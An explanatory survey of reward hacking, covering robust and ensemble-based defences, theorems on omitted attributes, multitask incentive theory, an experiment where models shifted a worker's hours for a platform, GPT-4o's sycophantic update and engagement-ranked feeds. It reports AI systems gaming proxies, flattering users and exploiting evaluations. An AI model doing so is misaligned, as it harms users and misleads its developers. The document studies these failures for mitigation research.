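Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every reward that has it. Their max-min method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of these rewards. If P is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is

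r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

The P² appears because the correlation already fixes how much true reward the policy gains by following the proxy, so only movement in other directions can lower the true reward without changing the proxy reward. In the three-output example at τ = 0.8, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.105, compared with 0.096 from the earlier bound. The guaranteed gain equals the actual gain because, with three kinds of output, only two rewards have the given correlation, up to scale and offset.

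In the traffic simulation, the earlier method's policy scored −19,600 under the worst reward with the assumed correlation, and the max-min policy scored −268. The extra caution made the gain in true reward about a quarter smaller. Max-min training raised true reward from the reference policy's −1,004 to −750, while the earlier method raised it to −666. In the pandemic simulation, max-min training did better on true reward as well, raising it from −12.0 to −11.0, while the earlier method lowered it to −12.8.

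Even so, a worst case of −268 is poor, because the reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set. Training therefore had not found the best policy for its objective. Liu and colleagues also tested a narrower version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. Against rewards of that form, this version's worst case was above 0 in both the traffic and pandemic simulations.

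Both methods need a value for r, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. If the developer picks the wrong value, a method intended to prevent net harm can cause it. In the tomato simulation, max-min training with an assumed r of 0.4 raised true reward from 5.96 to 8.24, but with an assumed r of 0.7, true reward fell to 0.16.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach changes the score instead of keeping the model close to the reference policy. Developers train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. They can then score an output low when its quality is uncertain, which is called pessimism.

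*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine the scores from several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models all give a good output a score of 1, but give a flawed one 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The good output scores 1 under all three rules. Ranking by the mean puts the flawed output first, with 1.6. The other two rules are more pessimistic and put the good output first, because the flawed output's lowest score is −1, and subtracting half its variance of 2.24 from its mean leaves 0.48.

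The experiment used five small reward models trained on the same gold-model labels, a quarter of which the team had deliberately reversed. Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, the gold score did not decline with either pessimistic rule but did decline with the mean. Final gold scores under all three rules were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

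An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five had scored the flawed output at 3, every rule would have ranked it first. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward when the members' errors average out to zero, but that any bias the members share remains. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, and worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the final training differed. Even then, some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

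The favourable experiment was unlikely to expose this problem fully. Its gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so apart from random noise, the labels contained no errors for the five reward models to share. If human annotators all overrated confident answers, every reward model trained on their labels would learn that preference.

### Robots that search against learned preferences

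*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests several of these defences on simulated robots that plan by searching. A cloned policy, trained to copy recorded behaviour, proposes a plan, and the planner generates 256 noisy variations of it. A learned reward model scores each variation over the next 20 steps. The planner averages the variations, giving more weight to higher scores, then carries out the first action and starts again. A temperature setting corresponds to τ, so a lower temperature means a harder search.

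In the drawer-opening task, the cloned policy alone opened the drawer every time, with a true return of 898. Hard search raised the true return to 1,090 when it used an accurate score. It was also run with a reward model trained on one person's 300 comparisons, which had the highest held-out accuracy of any reward model in the study, at 97%. The true return then fell to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

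The cause seems to be 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, but never when they left out those 55 pairs and ranked the rest correctly. The planner has to choose among near-identical plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

The KL penalty corresponds to weighting the plans exponentially, and the χ² penalty to weighting them linearly. Neither rule was reliable at a fixed low temperature. With 500 simulated labels, the drawer task returned 504 under the exponential rule and 480 under the linear rule. When both rules moved the planner equally far from the original proposals, their true returns were similar, so the linear rule helped mainly when it moved the planner less. This is much less favourable to the linear rule than the three-output example, where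 the shape of the weights made a large difference.

The chi-squared rule does have a better guarantee. If σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the proposed plans, a planner can lose up to σ × √χ² of its apparent gain. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans makes √χ² about 16. When scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best plan scores about 3 above average, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed gain is 3 − 0.5 × 16 = −5. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from the chi-squared rule with the temperature set so that λ × √χ² equals σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, the planner can't guarantee any gain and should not search.

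The remaining problem is estimating σ. Disagreement among five reward models understated it by a factor of up to 2.8, again because the models were trained on the same labels. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and checked how often the reward model ranked them the same way. With σ estimated this way, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer task and on a second task, sliding a plate. But its return was only 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's, so on these tasks even the safest form of search did worse than the cloned policy alone.

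The estimate also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked them, the rule relied too heavily on the score, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when a second person ranked them.

Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any penalty did on its own. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on these trajectories, hard search achieved a return of 834 instead of 504. Adding a pessimistic ensemble raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

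### What closeness buys

When true value has a limited range, staying close to the reference policy limits net harm. Wahi's limit on the change in average error, M × √(KL/2), also applies to the change in expected true value if M is the range of true value. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, any loss or gain is therefore at most 10% of that range. At 2 nats the formula allows a change equal to the whole range, so it offers no protection at the distances many training runs reach. Any further protection depends on assumptions about the errors, such as a known correlation or a light tail.

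The KL penalty is the same for a rare improvement as for an equally rare mistake. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts and a dangerous one equally often. Making either answer appear half the time requires a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats from the reference policy, so any limit that keeps the dangerous answer from becoming that common also holds back the excellent one. If the reference policy never gives the excellent answer, the trained policy can't give it under any finite limit.

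How much this matters depends on how good the reference policy is. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is nearly optimal and the guaranteed gain is not negative, the new policy is nearly optimal too. If the reference policy is poor, the same guarantee ensures only that the new policy is no worse. For example, a medical chatbot that misses most serious illnesses could still miss them after optimisation that meets this guarantee.

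## What happens when the reward leaves out something people value?

A reward can mismeasure or omit a quality that people value. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a rubric's calibration, which is how well its scores match human judgement, from its coverage, which is how many of the relevant qualities it includes. A more careful judge can improve calibration, but it can't give credit for a quality that no criterion mentions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also distinguishes neglect of unmeasured qualities from exploitation of a learned reward, and advises against combining the two into one rate.

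Yang and colleagues' comparison of two judges could detect only scoring errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to score answers against the rubrics. To find scoring errors, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share where three frontier models all rejected that credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

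To find dimensions missing from the rubric, the researchers asked the three frontier models to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run that used the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

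One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. This evidence is only correlational, and the judges who worked without a rubric were also AI models.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which training rewarded precision (content that is correct and necessary) as well as rubric coverage. Compared with training on rubric coverage alone, conciseness was 2.64 points higher, relevance 1.30 and factual correctness 0.76, with no loss of completeness. Safety was also 1.67 points higher, although the training did not reward it. An omitted quality can therefore improve if it tends to accompany a rewarded one.

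### Why an ignored attribute falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the opposite case, in which rewarded and unrewarded attributes compete for resources. Their model describes the world by a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot gradually changes the world to maximise a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

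By Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not yet have finished optimising.

This doesn't imply that people end up worse off, since the gains in rewarded attributes may outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level u, or below it:

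- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set, which mathematicians call compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. How low it must be depends on u and on the proxy.

The proof starts with all possible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. If an ignored attribute can fall further from there, the robot can use the freed resources to reach a higher score. That state must lie outside the set, so its utility is below u. Once the robot's score passes the highest score in the set, every state it visits has utility below u.

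The converse also holds. If the first condition fails, the robot can fully optimise at least one proxy without this result. For example, if utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, the robot can raise x forever and lower y by the same amount while utility stays at 10.

The second condition matters just as much. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, fully optimising happiness would leave welfare at −5.68 instead of 4.25. The robot would give up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness, because its proxy leaves out beauty.

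*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the model to an AI that runs the economy and maximises only one kind of consumption. The AI supplies as little as possible of everything else, which could include fresh water or breathable air. People die if that minimum is less than they need to survive.

### A recommender system that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest.

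Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, in that order, and that none can fall below zero. Their squares sum to 80, so some resources are unused. The table shows a system that first uses up the spare resources and then takes equally from diversity and well-being, without waste.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
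| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best achievable | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Full optimisation | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Using the spare resources raises utility from 16 to about 19.5. Reducing diversity and well-being somewhat then raises it further, because both started above their best levels. The system reaches the best achievable state at a proxy score of 10 but continues optimising. Full optimisation leaves a shortfall of 5.9 and net harm of 1.9. Nearly all the net harm comes from gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score, which lowers utility by 1.86 points.

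Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why utility rises and then falls using sensitivity, the extra utility from raising an attribute divided by the extra resources this takes. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Sensitivity starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement but only 0.08 for the other two attributes, so moving resources to the rewarded attributes raises utility. Utility peaks when all four sensitivities are 0.1, and any further transfer lowers it.

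The choice of proxy affects the path as well as the end point. If the designers had rewarded diversity and well-being instead, using the spare resources would have raised utility to 17.6, and every later transfer would have lowered it. Full optimisation would again end at 14.1. Rewarding any three attributes would end at 17.3, which is short of 20 but better than the starting point. The zero floor prevents the missing attribute from falling far enough to cancel the gains in the other three.

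The early improvement also depends on the robot not wasting resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without this assumption, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the robot off immediately. If left on, it could raise its proxy score by destroying a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue.

One proposed remedy is to stop the system from changing the ignored attributes. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and utility would settle at 19.5. This is a good result, but it requires the system to protect attributes that its designers may not be able to list. Another proposed remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change.

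### Every attribute included, but in the wrong proportions

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't solve the problem if their weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off differently from how people do. Fully optimising such a proxy leads to a state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Every such state, including the one people like least, ranks highest under some proxy of this kind.

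In the recommender example, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement seven times the weight of diversity and well-being. Full optimisation leads to levels of 7, 7, 1 and 1, and utility returns to its starting value of 16. With weights of ten to one, utility falls to 15.5. With weights of three to one, it reaches 17.9, so correcting the proportions can matter as much as adding an attribute.

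*Fragility of Value* describes a restaurant agent with reliable data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Its proxy reward includes everything the owners value, but if they set the wrong trade-off between meals and satisfaction, the agent can buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible, with no satisfied customers.

Rubrics may have both problems. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found that the rubric for a single prompt covers only two to five dimensions of quality. The total rubric reward rose throughout training, while answer quality improved and then declined. The reward from explicit conciseness criteria fell steadily, as one would expect if other criteria outweighed them.

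### When a weaker reward works better

Economists faced a version of this problem, which they call multi-task moral hazard, in debates about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which tests measure, or on reasoning, which they don't. A bonus for test results may lead the teacher to work harder, but it also gives the teacher a reason to spend less time on reasoning, since that time could be used to earn the bonus.

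Their model gives the best size for the bonus. Let b₁ be the value of a little more work on basic skills, b₂ the value of a little more on reasoning, and s the amount of reasoning work that each extra unit of basic-skills work displaces. If risk plays no role, the best bonus per unit is

bonus = b₁ − s × b₂.

Suppose b₁ is 10 and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on reasoning. If b₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6. If b₂ is 20, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the tests measure them accurately. If b₂ is above 20, the school would do best to penalise high test scores. If the two kinds of work complement each other, s is negative and the bonus should exceed 10.

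Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care and attention to detail. They assume that an hour of either activity takes the contractor the same effort, and that the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care. If the homeowner pays any bonus for punctuality, the contractor then puts all their effort into it, and the homeowner gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide a normal day's work as the homeowner asks.

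The fixed wage succeeds only because the contractor will do some careful work without a bonus for it. The equivalent for an AI system is a reference policy that already performs reasonably well on the qualities the reward omits, since weaker optimisation can preserve those qualities but can't create them.

A developer can weaken the incentive by using a stronger KL penalty, drawing fewer outputs in best-of-n or stopping training earlier. In the recommender example, stopping at a proxy score of 10 instead of 14.1 raises final utility from 14.1 to 20. But a developer needs some information about the true objective to know where to stop, as with Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law.

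Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports weaker rewards, but also supports giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another, so that a strong incentive for the first worker doesn't distort the second's work. Restrictions can also substitute for incentives, which is close to forbidding a robot to change attributes its reward ignores.

The theory fits some features of ordinary employment. Fast-food franchisees, who benefit if their restaurant gains value, keep at least 90% of sales revenue. Managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profits. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a strong sales bonus would draw these managers away from protecting the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and doesn't belong to them.

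### A distortion index for AI systems

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multi-task model to AI. In its model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension. Each dimension has a true weight w, its value to the principal, and each covered dimension also has a reward weight r.

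The system behaves as if it gave each dimension an effective weight:

covered: λr + (1 − λ)w

not covered: (1 − λ)w.

The alignment gap, λ, is the degree to which behaviour is driven by the reward rather than by the principal's goals. The distortion index, D, is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. For every dimension the reward doesn't cover, D equals 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that covering only some dimensions causes a shortfall whenever λ is between 0 and 1.

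Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one. Let all the weights be 1, and let quality in each dimension equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The system gains most when another unit of effort would be worth the same in both dimensions, which happens when the effort in each is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| Alignment gap λ | Index, covered | Index, uncovered | Effort on uncovered dimension | Welfare lost |
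|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 23% |

At a gap of 0.5, the uncovered dimension loses more than half its effort, but welfare falls by only about 5%. The loss is small because the covered dimension improves and the first units of effort on the uncovered one achieve the most. At 0.9, the system puts almost no effort into the uncovered dimension. Putting in none would reduce welfare by 29%.

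In this model, a smaller λ always helps, because the system spends its whole budget whatever the reward is. Real training also improves the system, so weakening the reward can lose some of that improvement. The model leaves this out, so it can't be used to find the best strength for the reward, which was Holmstrom and Milgrom's main question.

Wang and Huang suggest using the index before deployment to find the dimensions most at risk. Developers could estimate reward weights from the reward model's gradients, true weights from user studies, and λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. For example, if a reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, the index for satisfaction will be higher, which predicts flattery.

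The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but its absolute value can mislead. Wang and Huang state that a covered dimension with an index below 1 gets less effort than it should. Lowering the reward weight in the two-dimension case from 1 to 0.8, with λ at 0.5, gives a counterexample. The covered dimension's index falls to 0.9, but the dimension still receives 76% of the effort, above the best share of 50%, because 0.9 is well above the other dimension's 0.5. The index also can't be used to detect a quality that nobody thought to list.

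The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses a different formula under the same name. It measures how well a set of tests covers each dimension, divides that by the figure for the best-covered dimension, and subtracts the result from 1. A high value therefore indicates neglect, whereas in Wang and Huang's index a low value does.

### Does giving a system more tools make the loss grow without limit?

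Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking grows without bound as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or code execution. Each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds at least one dimension of quality. If every pair interacts, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, as they assume, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero.

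Suppose developers cover five dimensions for each tool, and the total number of dimensions rises from 55 with 10 tools to 5,050 with 100 tools. Coverage would then fall from 91% (50 of 55) to about 10% (500 of 5,050).

Wang and Huang's conclusion that distortion grows does not follow. They base it on the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls, and cite their earlier theorem for that claim. But the theorem proves only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, not that less coverage causes more loss.

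Extending the two-dimension case to many equally valuable dimensions shows the gap in the argument. In the table, λ stays at 0.9 and the loss is a share of the best achievable welfare. In the "fixed weight" column, every covered dimension has a reward weight of 1. In the "fixed total" column, the reward weights add up to the total true weight of all dimensions, so the weight on each covered dimension grows as fewer dimensions are covered.

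| Tools | Share of dimensions covered | Loss, fixed weight | Loss, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 42% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 23% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

With a fixed weight per dimension, the relative loss peaks when coverage is about 9% and shrinks as coverage falls further. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, too few dimensions are rewarded to draw much effort from the rest, and the principal's goals guide most of what the system does. If the effort budget stays the same, the absolute loss keeps rising because the best achievable welfare also rises with the number of dimensions, but the loss levels off.

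If the total is fixed, the reward becomes concentrated on fewer and fewer dimensions as coverage falls, and the system neglects almost everything else. Falling coverage is therefore dangerous when it comes with a matching increase in pressure on the dimensions still covered. Wang and Huang's assumptions don't determine whether that increase occurs. Even if it does, the proportional loss can't exceed 100% in this model.

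Counting dimensions can also understate what an evaluation covers, because one number can depend on many qualities. Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single score for the whole task could account for every interaction between tools, and reply that such a score provides only one dimension of feedback. But if that score equalled the principal's welfare, maximising it would produce the best allocation in their own model. Even a single test of whether a finished program works can detect a fault in any of the tools that contributed to it. Such a test may still miss poor security or code that is hard to maintain, so it matters which qualities affect the score.

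In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that AI agents generally exploited their evaluations more often as tasks had more steps, with the rate levelling off at six or seven steps. Every agent had the same tools, so the study didn't test the effect of having more of them. Wang and Huang propose testing this directly by giving one model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

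## What has the divergence cost people in practice?

Studies of deployed systems usually measure how far a system shifted people's choices, but seldom how much welfare those people lost. The size of the shift alone doesn't determine the loss, because the same shift does more harm to someone who is already far from their best choice.

Suppose an AI assistant sets a freelancer's working week, and 40 hours would be best for the freelancer. Welfare falls with the square of the distance from 40:

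welfare lost = (hours − 40)².

| Hours worked | Welfare lost | Further loss from one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 | 25 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 | 21 |

Working six minutes more lowers welfare by 0.01 points at 40 hours and by 2.01 points at 50 hours, about 200 times as much. Economists call the loss at 40 hours second-order because it is proportional to the square of the error, and the loss at 50 hours first-order because it is roughly proportional to the error. The losses differ because the welfare curve is flat at its 40-hour peak but falls by 20 points per hour at 50 hours.

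Small errors in the score can therefore do little harm. If the score equals welfare plus a bonus of b points per hour worked, the assistant chooses 40 + b/2 hours and the freelancer loses b²/4 points of welfare. A bonus of 0.2 reduces welfare by 0.01 points, while a bonus of 20, which is 100 times as large, reduces it by 10,000 times as much.

This holds only when the error changes smoothly from one choice to the next. Suppose instead that the score is right everywhere except at 50 hours. If it overrates that week by 99 points, the assistant still chooses 40 hours and the freelancer loses nothing. If it overrates it by 101 points, the assistant chooses 50 hours and the freelancer loses 100, so a small change in the score at a single point can cause a large, first-order loss.

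### The execution wedge

*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) applies the distinction to income tax. Standard tax theory assumes that people choose the working hours that are best for them. If a small tax rise then leads them to work slightly less, the change in hours has almost no effect on their welfare, so the government has to consider only the extra tax they pay and the effect on revenue. This shortcut fails if an AI agent chooses the hours, because the agent may not have chosen the best hours for each person, in which case even a small change can affect their welfare.

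Zhang and colleagues call that slope the marginal execution wedge:

wedge = value of the take-home pay from earning a little more − cost of the effort to earn it.

Both terms use the person's true preferences. The wedge is zero if the agent chooses as the person would, negative if it makes the person work too much, and positive if it makes them work too little. Perrier's divergence compares the levels of two objectives at a given choice, whereas the wedge is the slope of the person's own welfare at that choice.

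If the assistant has chosen 50 hours, a tax that leads it to cut one hour raises the freelancer's welfare by 19 points, before counting the tax itself. If it has chosen 30 hours, the same cut lowers welfare by 21 points. A higher tax rate therefore does extra good where agents cause overwork and extra harm where they cause too little work.

Tax records can't show how large the wedge is. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues construct two economies with the same workers, tax rates, incomes and responses to tax, but the agents assign different workers to some of the incomes. At a tax rate of 20%, for example, an income of 1.1 units is earned in one economy by a worker with a productivity of 1.1, who supplies 1 unit of labour, and in the other by a worker with a productivity of 1.85, who supplies 0.59 units. Under the utility function in their proof, the wedges are −1.39 and −0.44. Both people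 work too much, but reducing their incomes slightly helps the first about three times as much as the second, and the government can't tell which economy it is in because it sees the same figures in both.

A government that knew the wedge could calculate the welfare effect of a small tax change if it gave more weight to the workers who respond most. Suppose 90% of workers have no wedge and don't respond to the tax, while the other 10% have a wedge of −2 and do respond. The average wedge is −0.2, but the welfare effect of the tax change depends on the −2 wedge of the workers who respond.

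### What 4,500 model runs can show

Zhang and colleagues tested how five AI models handle such choices by giving them an invented decision about working hours. In each run, the model could choose from 27 possible weeks, from 5 to 70 hours, and saw the take-home pay, unmet need, fatigue and welfare score for each. The score was weekly pay minus a penalty for fatigue and 50 cents for every dollar by which pay fell short of $400. Across runs, the researchers varied the wage, the tax rate, the model's instructions and the randomness of its answers.

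In 900 runs, the models were instructed to choose the week with the highest score, and they did so 899 times. In the other 3,600 runs, the instructions added a platform's interest in getting more work completed. The models saw the same scores and chose the highest-scoring week in 84% of these runs.

| Model | Runs above best hours | Runs below | Average change in hours | Average score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
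| Claude | 9 of 720 | 0 | +0.03 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 21 of 720 | 15 | −0.07 | 1.66 |
| GLM | 20 of 720 | 65 | −0.70 | 16.02 |
| GPT-mini | 196 of 720 | 11 | +1.54 | 16.16 |
| Qwen | 132 of 720 | 92 | +0.15 | 15.43 |

Qwen's average change in hours was a tenth of GPT-mini's, but its average loss was nearly the same, because its increases and decreases largely cancelled out in the average change while each added to the loss. GLM departed from the best week much less often than either, but a few of its errors lost many points, with the worst losing 1,024. GPT-mini and Qwen added the most hours for the two lowest-paid workers, at 4.4 and 3.1 hours a week on average.

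These losses are on a score that the researchers designed, so they don't measure anyone's welfare. No worker received the recommendations, and a real worker could have ignored them. The instructions also created the conflict, so the runs show how models handle competing goals, not how training on a faulty reward model affects them.

The models' near-perfect results when there was no conflict depended on having the scores. In a follow-up, the models chose the best week in all 89 valid answers when they were given the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they were given the formula and had to calculate the scores themselves. Claude gave 18 of those 26 correct answers. An AI system can therefore have the right objective and still choose badly because it miscalculates.

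### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Evidence about real users is harder to find. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

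The proxy combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while user feedback gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 2. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With τ at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the frank answer by 55 in the first case and divides them by 7 in the second. The better answer goes from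 very likely to unlikely, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared much of the new reward's bias. A larger test of the same kind would probably have been just as favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

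The harm to users is inferred, because OpenAI published no measurement of the update's effect on their well-being. It did describe the model's behaviour and raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That many people could have been exposed to the update, but the figure doesn't measure how many were harmed. By withdrawing the update, the company in effect judged that it did net harm compared with the previous version.

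The role of the feedback reward is also partly inferred, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only this reward. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone today, but not whether it leaves them worse off in a month.

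Besides restoring the old version, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to adjust its training to steer models away from sycophancy. The new tests address the gap that let this update through, but testing will catch a different problem only if someone has thought to test for it.

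### Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have relied on a similar proxy for much longer. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will click on, share, reply to or spend time viewing, and put those posts first. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement. These systems differ from the reward models used to train chatbots, but they too optimise a learned score. The proxy is flawed because people also engage with posts they would prefer not to see.

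In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this by asking Twitter users what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Every user rated both sets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The audit randomised only the order of the tweets.

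The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
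| Readers' anger, all topics | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness, all topics | +0.12 |

If the chronological feed is the reference policy and users' answers are the measure of welfare, engagement ranking slightly improved welfare overall but reduced it for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed increased time spent on the platform. A company that looked only at time spent would have counted the political tweets as part of that success.

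Milli and colleagues then simulated a correction by choosing the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the 20 or so they had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

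Of the cases here, this one comes closest to measuring welfare directly, because the researchers asked the people affected about each tweet. But wanting to see a post is only part of well-being, and what people say they want is itself a proxy. The audit also covered only a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms did not significantly affect hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months.

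In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' broader values. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024, asked how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the ranking algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, these figures were −0.20 and +0.04.

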